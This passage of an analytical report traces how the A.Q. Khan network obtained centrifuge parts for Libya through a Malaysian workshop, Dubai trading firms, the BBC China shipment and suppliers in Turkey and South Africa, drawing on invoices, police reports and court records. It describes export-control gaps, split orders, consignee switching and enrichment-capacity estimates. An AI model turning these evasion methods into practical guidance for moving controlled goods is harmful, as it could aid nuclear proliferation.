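Bikar's own papers make the purchases look less innocent. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security obtained hundreds of them in 2004 and published a sample, *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). A June 2002 invoice from Bikar to Tinner at SCOPE covers metal for P2 parts and tubes of a stronger aluminium alloy for P1 rotors. Such tubes are on the nuclear dual-use lists and usually require a licence.

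The institute says that another Malaysian company, close to SCOPE, made the P1 rotors. The police report mentions neither the tubes nor a second company, and it cites the absence of rotating parts as evidence of how far SCOPE was from making a centrifuge. The invoice contradicts the statement that SCOPE bought only uncontrolled metal, but it does not refute the point about rotating parts, because SCOPE apparently did not machine the rotors. It is unclear whether Bikar broke any rule, because Singapore's main law on strategic exports took effect only in January 2003 and the sample does not show what licences, if any, Bikar held.

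A delivery note from November 2001 records that Prisma Wibawa, with Tinner as its contact, bought aluminium in Singapore for P2 motor housings and had it sent to a Swiss firm for machining. It is hard to see why a new Malaysian workshop with an oil-and-gas contract would do this. Anyone at the company who read the note had reason to ask about the purchase, although the explanation need not have involved centrifuges.

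Most of the correspondence is much more ordinary. In early March 2002, Bikar asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tube deliveries, which came originally from a Russian company, were of poor quality. SCOPE had checked the tubes and, at Tinner's request, faxed Bikar 15 drawings that showed the faults. The institute remarks on how openly the suppliers and buyers communicated. They could do so because a complaint about bad tubes doesn't reveal whether the customer is drilling for oil or enriching uranium.

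### Machine tools and measuring machines

The machines in the workshop were also of a kind that factories all over the world use for ordinary work. According to the police, Tinner installed computer-controlled metalworking machines from Britain and France, and SCOPE bought a Taiwanese-made saw and tool grinder from local agents. The police said that Tinner bought some of the machines through his father, Friedrich, and that others came through Traco, a Swiss company owned by his brother Marco. But the family said in its statement that no one else in the family had ever been involved.

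The only criminal case over SCOPE's supplies concerned measuring equipment, which is not on the police list. Mitutoyo, a Japanese manufacturer, had sold the Scomi group high-precision machines that check a finished part against its design. Centrifuge plants need such machines because their parts have to match very closely, but car and aircraft factories need them too. In August 2006 Tokyo police arrested Mitutoyo's president and four other executives on suspicion of exporting the machines without the permission Japanese law required. A Tokyo court convicted former executives in 2007 and gave them suspended prison sentences.

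The prosecution concerned what Mitutoyo had done in Japan and did not establish whether anyone in Malaysia knew what the machines were for. Scomi Group's chief executive, Shah Hakim Zain, said without elaborating that local and overseas police had investigated his company and cleared it of wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Malaysian company implicated in nuclear-related exports from Japan cleared, CEO says* (2006).

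### Parts that nuclear experts could not identify

The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and the Malaysian Institute of Nuclear Technology Research. The specialists said that even people with their training found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because other industries could use them too. The licensing board wrote that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components" and that nobody could assign them a definite use without seeing all, or a significant portion, of the assembly they came from.

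The police concluded from this that only someone who knew about the secret network could guess what the parts were for. That is a fair defence of SCOPE's machinists. If nuclear specialists could not recognise the parts even after the police had raised the question of centrifuges, a lathe operator who believed he was making oilfield fittings could not have recognised them either.

It is weaker evidence of what any official could have discovered. Malaysia had no enrichment industry, so its experts had probably never handled a centrifuge, and they were looking at pictures without dimensions or drawings. Engineers who had built centrifuges might have done better. The quantities could also have helped, since the crates contained exactly 2,208 each of three different parts, which suggests sets for 2,208 identical machines. A photograph of one part would not show the quantities, but the factory's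 order book might have if a suspicious official had known to ask for it.

### Why the police found no offence

The Malaysian police said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty controlled materials such as uranium and plutonium but not equipment such as centrifuge components. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access, including reports on exports of specialised nuclear equipment. In the police's view, the Protocol would not have covered these dual-use parts anyway. They also said that Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for controlling such components.

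Their reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is too generous. Article III also forbids member states to supply equipment specially designed for producing bomb-usable material unless the material comes under international safeguards. But the treaty binds governments, and a Malaysian court could hardly punish a company for breaching it unless Parliament had made the duty national law. The point about the Licensing Act was therefore the important one, because Malaysia had no statute that applied its treaty obligation to a workshop in Shah Alam.

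The report places much of the blame abroad. It says most of the people in the network came from Europe, where governments had signed the Additional Protocol and belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It adds that if the aluminium was a controlled item, Bikar should have reported the sale to the German government. This was partly an attempt to protect Malaysia's reputation, but several of the European suppliers did come from countries with far stricter rules.

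A catch-all control could have applied to Tahir and Tinner, who knew what the parts were for, but it would not have helped against SCOPE's managers if, as the police found, they did not know. Malaysia instead held Tahir from May 2004 under a security law that allowed detention without trial, so no Malaysian court tested his account of the factory.

### What the managers knew

The police concluded that SCOPE's management did not know the parts it was making were for centrifuges or that they were going to Libya. They said only Tahir and Tinner knew about the arrangements for Libya. SCOPE said that its customer, Gulf Technical Industries, had never disclosed what the parts were for. When reporters asked whether the United States might impose sanctions, the prime minister replied that he did not expect it "because of this one small incident", according to Malaysiakini's *Pak Lah shrugs off US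 sanctions report over nuclear deal*.

Tahir already had ties to Scomi, however. Lopez (2010) reported that he was a founding shareholder, with shares in Kaspadu held by his Malaysian wife. Kaspadu had a controlling 34 per cent of Scomi. Fox News found from public documents that Tahir was a Kaspadu director from December 2000 until early 2003, a period that covers the planning of the workshop and the first shipment. Malaysiakini cited a New York Times report that he and Kamaluddin had been friends since the mid-1990s.

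These ties could support either version. They gave Tahir the chance to tell Scomi's leaders what the parts were for, but they also made it easier to deceive them, because a company is less likely to investigate a customer when the contract comes from one of its own investors.

In July 2010 the website Malaysia Today published articles in which Tahir reportedly said that Shah Hakim and Kamaluddin, whom the police had cleared, had known where the parts were going. The 2004 police report relies heavily on Tahir's statements but contains no such accusation. By 2010 he was in a financial dispute with both men. In late 2009 his wife had filed a High Court suit on his behalf, claiming RM75 million that he said they owed him for his interest in Scomi.

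His motive in 2010 is a reason to doubt the accusation. But he also had reasons to be careful in 2004, when the Malaysian police questioned him and the prime minister's son was his business associate. No newspaper appears to have reported a ruling in the lawsuit. It concerned payment for shares, so a judge could have decided it without considering what anyone knew about centrifuges.

The American government disagreed with the Malaysian police. The US State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (January 2009) named Shah Hakim and SCOPE's general manager, Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, among those who had contributed to a nuclear programme "with requisite knowledge". The notice gives no evidence against either man. The sanctions on them included bans on American government contracts and on imports into the United States. The notice also froze the property of ten people, including Khan and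 Tahir, but not that of Shah Hakim or Shamsul Bahrin.

SCOPE was not on the sanctions list, but this proves little because the company had already closed. A leaked cable to American embassies, also titled *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), contains suggested answers for the press. One says that the department had not sanctioned companies that were no longer operating. In others, the department declined to explain individual decisions.

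Malaysia's foreign minister, Rais Yatim, said his country would not accept the allegation without proof and would make its own inquiries, according to The Nut Graph's *M’sia won’t accept claims without proof* (2009). The government does not seem to have published any findings. Scomi, which wanted to keep its American business, appointed a temporary three-man management committee that April, according to Business Recorder's *Malaysia Scomi names managers; chief executive in US probe* (2009).

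The US State Department lifted its sanctions on Shah Hakim in July 2011 (*Lifting of Sanctions on Person*, 2011). That does not show that he had known nothing, since the department also ended its sanctions on Tahir while still describing him as a key middleman (US State Department, 2019).

The published documents do not prove that any of SCOPE's managers knew about Libya, though the managers had some reasons to ask questions, such as the metal that went to Switzerland. A Bikar invoice from February 2002 names Shamsul Bahrin, and the Institute for Science and International Security counts him among those in charge of buying the aluminium, but buying metal is a normal task for a general manager. SCOPE's workers very probably did not know what they were making. American officials may have had stronger evidence from intelligence that they have not released.

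### Why the network chose Malaysia

Malaysian law did not cover the parts, but Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, argues that this only partly explains why the network made them there. He compared the Khan network's use of Malaysia with Iranian and North Korean operations there, and concluded that a country's level of development and the traffickers' personal connections often matter as much as lax regulation. Most countries with weak export laws could not have offered Tahir a precision workshop, and he lacked the connections in most of them that he had in Malaysia through his wife and business partners.

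Tahir already had a family, a board seat and a share in an engineering group in Malaysia before he needed a factory, which supports the argument about personal ties. He married a Malaysian in 1998 and obtained permanent residence. A Malaysian official quoted by The Washington Times (2004) said Khan attended the wedding of the deal's reputed middleman, presumably Tahir. Tahir joined Kaspadu's board in December 2000, and Griffin's note on machinery came three months later.

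The evidence for industrial development is more mixed. SCOPE's staff could run modern machine tools, and suppliers and shipping lines were close by. But the network brought in a Swiss consultant, European machines and metal from a dealer in Singapore. It needed a competent workforce and a respectable company from Malaysian industry, and it imported much of the rest. Malaysian industry still offered more than a warehouse in a free zone could. Salisbury notes that it is unusual for traffickers to manufacture in a third country, as the Khan network did in Malaysia and Turkey, and that most need only a place to buy from or ship through.

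Tahir did not say why he dropped his Turkish plan, so the decision is not a good test of the legal explanation. Turkey had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2000 and Malaysia was not a member, so a trafficker seeking weaker laws would have preferred Malaysia. But the network kept buying electrical equipment from Turkish suppliers, so Turkey's membership evidently did not deter it altogether. Another possible explanation is that the CIA steered the network to Malaysia, but Salisbury finds nothing in open sources to suggest this.

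Justin Hastings and Stephanie Lieggi disagreed about how much geography matters in such choices. Hastings made the case for geography in a 2012 article on the Khan network. One of his points, according to Salisbury, was that traffickers who can use a state's authority and resources are more likely to avoid commercial hubs in other countries. Lieggi replied in 2013 with "Technology, not geography, drives current nuclear trafficking decision making". In her view, one should look first at what the buyer needs and who can supply it.

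Libya's purchases give some support to both theories. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan sent uranium hexafluoride by air from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001, and that a number of complete centrifuges went the same way in 2001 or 2002. If so, the network could do without a hub when it had goods in Pakistan and a plane to carry them, as Hastings would expect. But it could not fill an order for 10,000 new centrifuges from Pakistan's stocks, so it had to manufacture them, and its search for workshops led it to Malaysia, which fits Lieggi's view. Tahir's connections explain better than either theory why the network chose this particular company.

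Weak law alone did not make Malaysia a favourite with other buyers. Salisbury cites a 2015 study of 122 cases of Iranian procurement by Ian Stewart and Nick Gillard of Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. China appeared in 38 of the cases and the United Arab Emirates in 13. Three cases involved Malaysia alone, and two more involved both Malaysia and Singapore. The United States, whose export controls are among the strictest anywhere, accounted for six. The study counts only cases that were discovered, so the American figure may partly reflect better policing. Even so, Iran's buyers evidently went where the goods and contacts were, including to countries with strict laws.

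## From Malaysia to Libya through Dubai trading firms

SCOPE's parent company said in February 2004 that the factory had shipped four consignments to Gulf Technical Industries (GTI) in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to the Taipei Times (2004). But the Malaysian police went through the factory's records and reported that all four went to another Dubai firm, Aryash Trading Company. They also found a packing list addressed to GTI, but those goods went to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. If the police read the records correctly, SCOPE delivered nothing to GTI, the company it called its customer.

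Scomi's statement may have been honest. Buyers often have goods delivered to a warehouse or another company, and Scomi may simply have named the buyer. But somebody at the factory, perhaps Urs Tinner, had to supply Aryash's name for four consignments, and Scomi left that name out of its public account.

### The packing list of August 2002

The packing list addressed to GTI is dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of the four consignments, and gives a Dubai post office box. Tinner then told the factory to send the goods to Desert Electrical, which had a different box number. A second set of documents covers that delivery. The police attached both sets to their report without commenting on the August date.

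The year on the list may be a typing error. SCOPE sent its last consignment in August 2003, so a list dated 1 August 2003 would fit the schedule. But that consignment would then have gone to Desert Electrical, and the police say all four consignments went to Aryash.

Accepting the date as correct raises fewer problems than treating it as an error. SCOPE would then have sent five consignments, an early one to Desert Electrical and four later ones to Aryash. It could well have had goods to send by August 2002. Tahir had secured the contract in 2001, according to Arab News, and the Institute for Science and International Security published an invoice for aluminium delivered to SCOPE in February 2002. Tinner had been working full time at SCOPE since April. The early consignment may have been a batch of samples for the customer to approve.

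Libya's account of its deliveries gives this reading weak support. Libya said that the first parts for its 10,000 P2s arrived in December 2002, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). SCOPE's December consignment could have been among them only if it reached Dubai, changed hands and completed a second voyage within the month. Parts that left Malaysia in August would have had plenty of time. But other workshops were also supplying Libya, so the first parts to arrive may not have come from SCOPE.

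An early fifth consignment is therefore the more likely explanation. A bill of lading or a Dubai customs entry would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published either.

### Gulf Technical Industries

Peter Griffin founded GTI and still owned part of it in 2004, according to the Taipei Times. His son Paul managed it. The company's registration with Dubai's chamber of commerce listed its business as "pumps, engines, valves and spare parts", and another website described it as a steel trader. An order for aluminium fittings for the oil industry would have suited such a business, so GTI's name on a packing list was unlikely to worry anyone in Malaysia.

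Paul Griffin denied that GTI had bought anything from Malaysia. He told The Guardian, in an interview published in the Mail & Guardian as *'I was framed'* (2004), that he learned of Scomi's statement from an early-morning phone call. He said he would have ordered precision parts from Europe, where he knew what he was getting. By his account, his dealings with Tahir consisted of buying some computers from Tahir's company in 2003 and asking him to deal with a computer virus. The article reported that GTI's registered office smelled of paint and seemed to be awaiting a new tenant. Griffin said the company had moved.

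Several details are compatible with his denial. Scomi's executives said they had negotiated with Tahir, who told them he represented GTI. The police call the order Tahir's and do not say who paid for it. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reports that a man at SCOPE told reporters the factory had worked from drawings GTI provided, but the staff told the police that Tinner handled the drawings and took them back. The goods also went to other addresses. Tahir could have used GTI's name without Paul Griffin's knowledge, though Scomi and Griffin each had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else.

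It is harder to believe that Peter Griffin knew nothing. If his signature on the March 2001 note is genuine, he was advising on SCOPE's machinery within a year of founding GTI. Tahir told police that Griffin had drawn up the plans for Libya's own centrifuge-parts workshop. Griffin himself said he had supplied material to Khan when Khan was first developing Pakistan's nuclear capabilities.

Griffin also had old connections to Dubai's trading companies. A journalist recalls in a Washington Institute article that in 1980 he traced inverters bought in Canada to Khalid Jassim General Trading, a Dubai company whose director was then Griffin's business partner. This is apparently the firm that Mishra names as the recipient of Canadian equipment for Pakistan. The association is a reason to look closely at Griffin's later business, but it doesn't show what he knew about SCOPE's parts twenty years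 later.

British customs officers investigated Peter Griffin for four years, in about a dozen countries. By January 2008 they appeared to have dropped the case, according to Dawn, which relayed a Sunday Times report. Griffin said there was no evidence and that the prosecutors had seen no chance of winning. He denied involvement in any weapons programme, and no authority had prosecuted him by then.

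Laufer describes GTI as a front company for the network, but SCOPE's papers support the narrower claim that someone used GTI's name for an order whose goods went elsewhere.

### SMB Computer

American officials put more emphasis on Tahir's own business. President George W. Bush said in a February 2004 speech that Tahir had used SMB Computer as a front for the Khan network and as cover for moving centrifuge parts to its clients, according to Arabian Business' *SMB Computer suspected of involvement in nuclear ring*.

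SMB sold computers and information technology. Dubai government records cited by the Taipei Times show that Tahir founded the company in 1981 and at first owned 49 per cent. An Emirati citizen held the other 51 per cent, as the law required. The company later became a division of SMB Group. The Malaysian police wrote that Tahir and his brother owned the group and that Tahir was its managing director.

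The brother, Seyed Ibrahim Bukhari, contradicted this, saying that the group dealt only in legal computer sales and that Tahir neither owned a share of it nor helped manage it. The claim about Tahir's role may have been formally true by the time of the speech, if he had given up his shares and position, but it is hard to reconcile with the police account of a few days later. Paul Griffin, who had his own reasons for describing his dealings with Tahir as ordinary, also said he had bought computers from Tahir's company.

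The public evidence that SMB moved SCOPE's parts is thin. SMB does not appear in any of the shipping documents that the police describe, and a Scomi executive, Meena Kanthaswamy, said that Tahir had never mentioned it. Bush presumably relied on intelligence that his government did not publish with the accusation. Tahir may have used SMB's office, contacts or bank accounts for the shipments without telling the people who sold its computers.

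Emirati officials said little. Dubai's public prosecutor declined to comment, Arab News reported. According to Dawn's *UAE denies businessman's link* (2004), the governor of the central bank, Sultan Nasser Al Suweidi, described the reports about Tahir as speculation and said the authorities might investigate his finances if they found "something real". The same article calls Tahir the head of GTI, which conflicts with the other accounts. The mistake is understandable if Tahir had been presenting himself as GTI's representative.

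SMB was an ordinary city company with a majority Emirati partner, and GTI's registered office was in a building on a main road, with a car dealer and a tailor on the ground floor. The right to own a company outright in the Jebel Ali Free Zone, though useful to other traders, does not explain why either company was in Dubai.

### Aryash and Desert Electrical

The public knows least about the two firms that received SCOPE's goods. The police named Aryash as the consignee of the four consignments but did not identify its owner or its usual business. They gave Desert Electrical's post office box but did not say who ran the firm. The names suggest general trading and electrical manufacturing, but this is weak evidence of what either firm did. Neither appears to have responded publicly, and the police did not accuse either of knowing what was in the boxes.

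SCOPE's staff had no strong reason to object to the names. Trading companies in Dubai handle all sorts of goods, and Scomi described the parts as "semi-finished", so they could have been going to another factory for further work. An electrical factory was a slightly odd place to send oilfield fittings, but Tinner was the technical consultant and could easily have explained it.

Aryash took in the goods under its own name, and they later turned up in containers bound for Libya. A front company would do this, but so would an honest warehouse business that a customer had paid to accept a delivery, and the paperwork would look much the same. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know who owned Aryash, who instructed it and whether it charged an ordinary fee.

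### From Aryash to the ship

The evidence for the next part of the route comes more from statements than from documents. The Malaysian police wrote that Tahir sent the containers from Dubai to Libya aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. American and British investigators said GTI had put the cargo on board, according to the Taipei Times. Both accounts could be right if Tahir booked the shipment in GTI's name. Paul Griffin said the shipping company had told him it had never heard of GTI, and he expected the bill of lading to clear him.

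A freight forwarder, a company that books cargo space for others, may explain some of the confusion. Tahir told the police that another consignment on the ship had been sent through a firm called TUT Shipping. If the SCOPE parts were also sent through it, the carrier might have known only the forwarder.

The shipping company called the job "a regular container transport from Dubai to Libya", so it evidently did not consider the destination secret. SCOPE's papers covered the shipment only as far as Dubai and the ship's papers covered only the trip from there, so Tahir just needed to keep anyone from comparing the two.

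Albright and Hinderstein write that the network repackaged goods in Dubai, but the wooden boxes in the seized containers still had SCOPE's logo on them. Someone had apparently moved the factory's crates into containers without replacing or repainting them. The logo later helped investigators connect the cargo to Shah Alam, even though no SCOPE document mentioned Libya.

The police call this movement a transshipment, perhaps loosely. If Aryash first imported the parts through Dubai customs, it was a re-export, and Dubai should have had declarations for both the import and the re-export. The published documents do not show which it was.

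### False certificates and false explanations

Albright and Hinderstein write that the network's workshops, as a group, sent finished goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates. Dawn's summary of their institute's study makes the same claim about the Turkish workshops that made motors and frequency converters. It lists SCOPE among the network's workshops but does not mention a certificate specifically for SCOPE's parts. It also does not identify the supposed end user or the person who signed, and no copy of such a certificate appears to be public.

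SCOPE may well have been an exception, because Malaysia did not require a licence for its parts and so had no reason to ask for an end-user certificate. According to The Washington Times, a Scomi spokeswoman said the company had no duty to inform the government of the export beyond routine customs procedures. The only SCOPE papers the police cite are delivery notes and packing lists, and they mention no end-user certificate, genuine or false.

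Tahir gave SCOPE a false purpose for the parts. The staff understood that they were for the petroleum and gas industry in Dubai, and Scomi's spokeswoman maintained that SCOPE had sold them in good faith and that GTI had misled it if they ended up in centrifuges, according to Energy News Bulletin. The shipping papers named Aryash, which appears to have been accurate, since the police believed that the goods did go there. Aryash's name did not show Malaysian customs who the final user was, but customs had no rule that required the exporter to name one.

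The August 2002 packing list is the only SCOPE document in the police account that names a consignee who did not receive the goods. The factory also had a second set of papers for that shipment, covering the delivery to Desert Electrical. A false consignee usually keeps officials from learning where goods went, but an official who asked SCOPE for its complete file could have found out.

An earlier case also raised suspicion about the purpose of the goods, but no false certificate is known. At Khalid Jassim's office in Dubai, the journalist who wrote for the Washington Institute noticed a package of American infrared thermometers, supposedly for a cement factory in the neighbouring emirate of Sharjah. He later concluded that they would be ideal for measuring the temperature of a spinning centrifuge without touching it. They would also have been useful in a cement factory, so his suspicion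 remained unproven.

These distinctions affect what an official could have checked. A licensing officer who receives a false certificate can call the person it names and question the signature, and prosecutors may later be able to use it as evidence. SCOPE's exports left no such statement in a government file.

### What was in the five containers

Italian authorities examined the BBC China at Taranto on 4 October 2003 and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. The Malaysian police later published a list of the parts from SCOPE inside them. The total below is the sum of the police figures.

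| Kind of part | Pieces |
| --- | ---: |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| **Total** | **25,442** |

The police described these as "several items" from the cargo, so the list may be incomplete. Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* mentions only several thousand components, probably an early estimate. There is no independent confirmation because the Americans denied IAEA inspectors access to the material from the ship, according to the Mail & Guardian.

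A centrifuge has one outer casing, so 2,208 casings would have covered 22 per cent of Libya's order for 10,000 machines. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 2,208 finished P2s could have enriched enough uranium for about two bombs a year. But the cargo contained only nine of the roughly 100 kinds of component in a P2, and Libya had still received no rotating parts by December 2003, according to the IAEA.

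The other quantities do not match one another. There were only 400 clamp holders but 10,549 positioners, nearly five for every casing. Perhaps each machine needed several positioners, or SCOPE had already made enough for the entire order, plus some spares. The police do not say how many of each part a machine needed, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the network seems to have sent parts as they became available rather than waiting for complete sets.

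SCOPE made more than the seized cargo. It produced 14 kinds of part, only nine of which are on the list, and had been sending goods to Dubai for at least nine months before the ship sailed. Fox News reported that SCOPE had produced more than 25,000 parts for GTI, but that figure is so close to the police total for the ship that the two probably have the same origin.

The institute estimated that the contract was much larger. According to Dawn, it put SCOPE's share at up to about 15 per cent of all the components the network wanted for Libya. The whole order was for about a million components, so SCOPE's share would be as many as 150,000, or roughly six times the number on the police list. SCOPE may not have made them all. The police and Scomi both said the contract was finished in August 2003, but neither published the total number of pieces.

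Some of the missing pieces may already have been in Libya. A large number of P2 components had arrived there by the end of 2003, and those that IAEA inspectors examined in January 2004 were still in unopened boxes. The agency was then still investigating their origin, so its report does not establish how many SCOPE had made.

### The container that reached Libya

Another container of P2 components arrived in Libya in March 2004. The IAEA reported that the authorities who seized the BBC China had missed it, and that Libya notified inspectors when it arrived. Agency officials said the container had been on the same ship, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*. The container later left Libya with the rest of the programme's equipment.

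Business Recorder reported that an expert familiar with the IAEA investigation told Reuters the components in the container had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai, so they probably did not come from SCOPE.

The Malaysian police may have described this cargo before it arrived. Their report of 20 February 2004 includes Tahir's claim that the BBC China had also carried aluminium castings and a "dynamo" from Gunas Jireh, the Turkish engineer, and that nobody had stopped them. The police found this so surprising that they cited it as a reason to be sceptical of the whole action against the ship. The consignment came from Turkey, passed through Dubai and stayed on the ship, so it sounds very much like the container that Libya reported the following month. The match is not perfect, because Tahir said the goods were for Libya's workshop, while the IAEA described the container's contents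 as centrifuge components.

The published accounts also don't explain why the container took five months to arrive. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Italians released the ship and that it continued to Libya with the undetected container, which would suggest delivery in the autumn of 2003. The container may have waited in another port, or in a Libyan one before anyone recorded it.

Libya also told the IAEA that some of the centrifuge components it had ordered never arrived. In June 2004, a US State Department official gave the Arms Control Association three possible explanations: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or someone else had them. The department was still investigating.

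## Orders split between Turkey, Europe and South Africa

SCOPE's aluminium parts were a small share of what Libya wanted. According to the IAEA, Libya received two sample P2 centrifuges in September 2000, ordered 5,000 more and later raised the number to 10,000. The order also covered stations to feed in the uranium gas and collect it afterwards, vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems. The network's middlemen hired others to make most of this. The agency lists 13 countries where they found suppliers or shippers: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

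Investigators call this a split order, one divided among makers, buyers or shipments so that none of them shows the whole.

### One supplier's share of a million parts

The estimate that 10,000 P2s could supply about ten bombs a year is based on their enrichment capacity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which express the effort of dividing uranium into a richer and a poorer portion. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 P2s provide roughly 50,000 units a year, or five per machine, and that a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes 200. The machines could therefore produce about 250 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each.

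SCOPE made 14 of the roughly 100 kinds of component in this order of a million parts. None of the drawings in its factory showed the parts that spin. Its contract was worth about $3.4 million. The Mail & Guardian (2006), citing Der Spiegel, reports that Tahir told German investigators he had handled $85 million from Libya. If both figures are right, SCOPE's share of the money was 4 per cent.

The factory did know its quantities, but a company that built pumps for oilfields might also have ordered thousands of identical casings.

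The network probably divided the work for practical reasons as well as for secrecy. A workshop with 30 staff could not have made a million parts, and few factories of any size make everything from motors and magnets to castings and precision tubes. Car makers also buy most of their parts from specialists. An order for a few kinds of component, with no explanation of the rest, was therefore normal for a subcontractor.

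### Electrical equipment and castings from Turkey

Most public information about the two Turkish suppliers comes from Tahir's statements, which Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published. Selim Alguadis, an engineer, allegedly supplied Libya with electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Gunas Jireh (also spelled Gunes Cire), the former Siemens employee with whom Tahir had first planned to make centrifuge parts, allegedly supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo at Khan's request.

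Some independent evidence supports a Turkish role. The IAEA found that the network had obtained P2 motors, the converters that drive them, bases and magnets from foreign suppliers, and Turkey is on its list of 13 countries. The expert quoted by Business Recorder said the container that reached Libya in March 2004 held components assembled in Turkey. This evidence does not confirm which man supplied which goods.

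Tahir also said that he sent Alguadis's electrical equipment through Dubai to Libya two weeks after the Italians seized SCOPE's parts. The Malaysian police found it "unusual" that nobody stopped the goods, and hinted that Western governments had singled out Malaysia. A simpler explanation is that the governments knew about SCOPE's crates but not about Alguadis's equipment. Albright and Hinderstein conclude from the Turkish parts that stayed on the BBC China that seizures depend on intelligence, which can be incomplete even in the best cases.

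It is hard to judge what either man knew. The police believed that some suppliers, generally those who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, were aware that their goods could be for centrifuges, and they wrote that Alguadis was said to have known Khan since then. This is a reason for suspicion, but electrical cabinets and voltage regulators are standard equipment in any large factory, and the police do not record what anyone told Alguadis about their use. They say even less about Jireh, apart from the claim that the request came from Khan.

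Turkey was also useful because it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did South Africa. Albright and Hinderstein write that companies in member states could buy from other members with essentially no checks on the end use. A European firm that sold components to a Turkish electrical company had less to explain to its licensing office than one that sold them to a trader in Dubai. The Turkish company could then build the components into something larger and export it. Splitting the order among countries therefore gave the network access to goods as well as concealment, as long as the Turkish authorities did not look closely at exports.

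### A "water purification" plant in South Africa

The evidence from South Africa is much better because it went through a court. The Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents* include an indictment, a plea agreement and an affidavit by Tahir.

Gerhard Wisser, a German, ran Krisch Engineering in Johannesburg. Prosecutors alleged that in July 1999 he travelled to Dubai for technical discussions with Gotthard Lerch and others. The Mail & Guardian reported from the charge sheet that Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer at Krisch, asked Johan Meyer for help later that year, and that most of the manufacturing was to take place at Meyer's company, Tradefin Engineering. Krisch lent Geiges to Tradefin for the project. Lerch supplied the technology for the vacuum piping, according to the Arms Control Association.

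The Dubai meeting took place more than a year before Libya received its sample P2s. The network was evidently planning the plant before Libya placed the order the IAEA describes. This may be why some accounts date the deal to the late 1990s and others to 2000.

Tradefin built the systems that would connect the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. These systems included units to feed uranium hexafluoride into the machines and draw off the enriched gas. When South African investigators searched the premises in September 2004, they found about 200 tonnes of equipment in 11 shipping containers, the Mail & Guardian reported.

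According to the charge sheet, the equipment was for a cascade of 5,832 centrifuges. This is closer to Libya's first order of 5,000 than to the final 10,000, so the design may date from before the increase. But Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for 10,000 P2s during a training visit to another African country. The agency did not name the country, but it was very probably South Africa, since prosecutors said Wisser had arranged for two Libyans to inspect the work at Tradefin in June 2002. The charge sheet may describe only part of the plant, or the Libyans may have assumed that what they saw would serve their whole order.

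Wisser and Geiges said they had believed the equipment was for a water purification plant in an unknown country. A magistrate found their explanations lacked "the ring of truth" and pointed to Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Wisser had told German police that his company had done no business with Libya and that he had received no money from Libya, the Mail & Guardian reported. That could have been literally true if middlemen placed the orders and paid the bills.

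He gave up this defence in September 2007. He pleaded guilty to making systems for Libya's centrifuge plant between 1999 and 2003 and to trying to export them in 2003, according to a statement by the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007), a government body. In an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop as *AQ Khan Trial*, he is reported to have acknowledged working with Khan, Tahir and Lerch.

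Wisser's other admissions make the water story even less believable. He had made three autoclaves (heated pressure vessels) for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in 1994 and 1995, and in 1995 he forged order forms to obtain vacuum equipment from Leybold Heraeus. With that history, he is unlikely to have thought a technical meeting with Lerch in Dubai was about drinking water. The plea agreement kept him out of prison, which gave him a motive to settle, but the equipment in the containers supports his plea.

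*Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) quotes from the journalist Steve Coll's interviews for The New Yorker, in which Geiges said that he was three years from retirement and that "rocking the boat" was not an option. He thought that if he went to the authorities he would lose his job and part of his pension, and might make a fool of himself if the project turned out to be legal. About two years into the work, he realised that the customers must be Middle Eastern.

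Geiges used a calculation to justify continuing the work. He said the cascade would produce five grams an hour, or just under 24 kilograms a year, about enough for one bomb, and at that rate the customer would need some two hundred years to catch up with Israel. His arithmetic was wrong, as five grams an hour is nearly 44 kilograms a year. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures, 5,832 P2s would have made about 146 kilograms a year, enough for almost six bombs. It is unclear when Geiges first did the calculation, but if he did it during the work, he cannot also have believed that he was purifying water. He and Lerch were later convicted after deals with prosecutors, as reported in Deutsche Welle's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* and Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal*.

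According to Wisser, Meyer received 38 million rand for the project, roughly $6 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used. Wisser admitted to a commission of one million euros. German investigators reportedly believed that Wisser had received up to ten times as much, based on Tahir's word. Wisser later agreed to surrender 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand as proceeds of crime, though this also covered his work for Pakistan.

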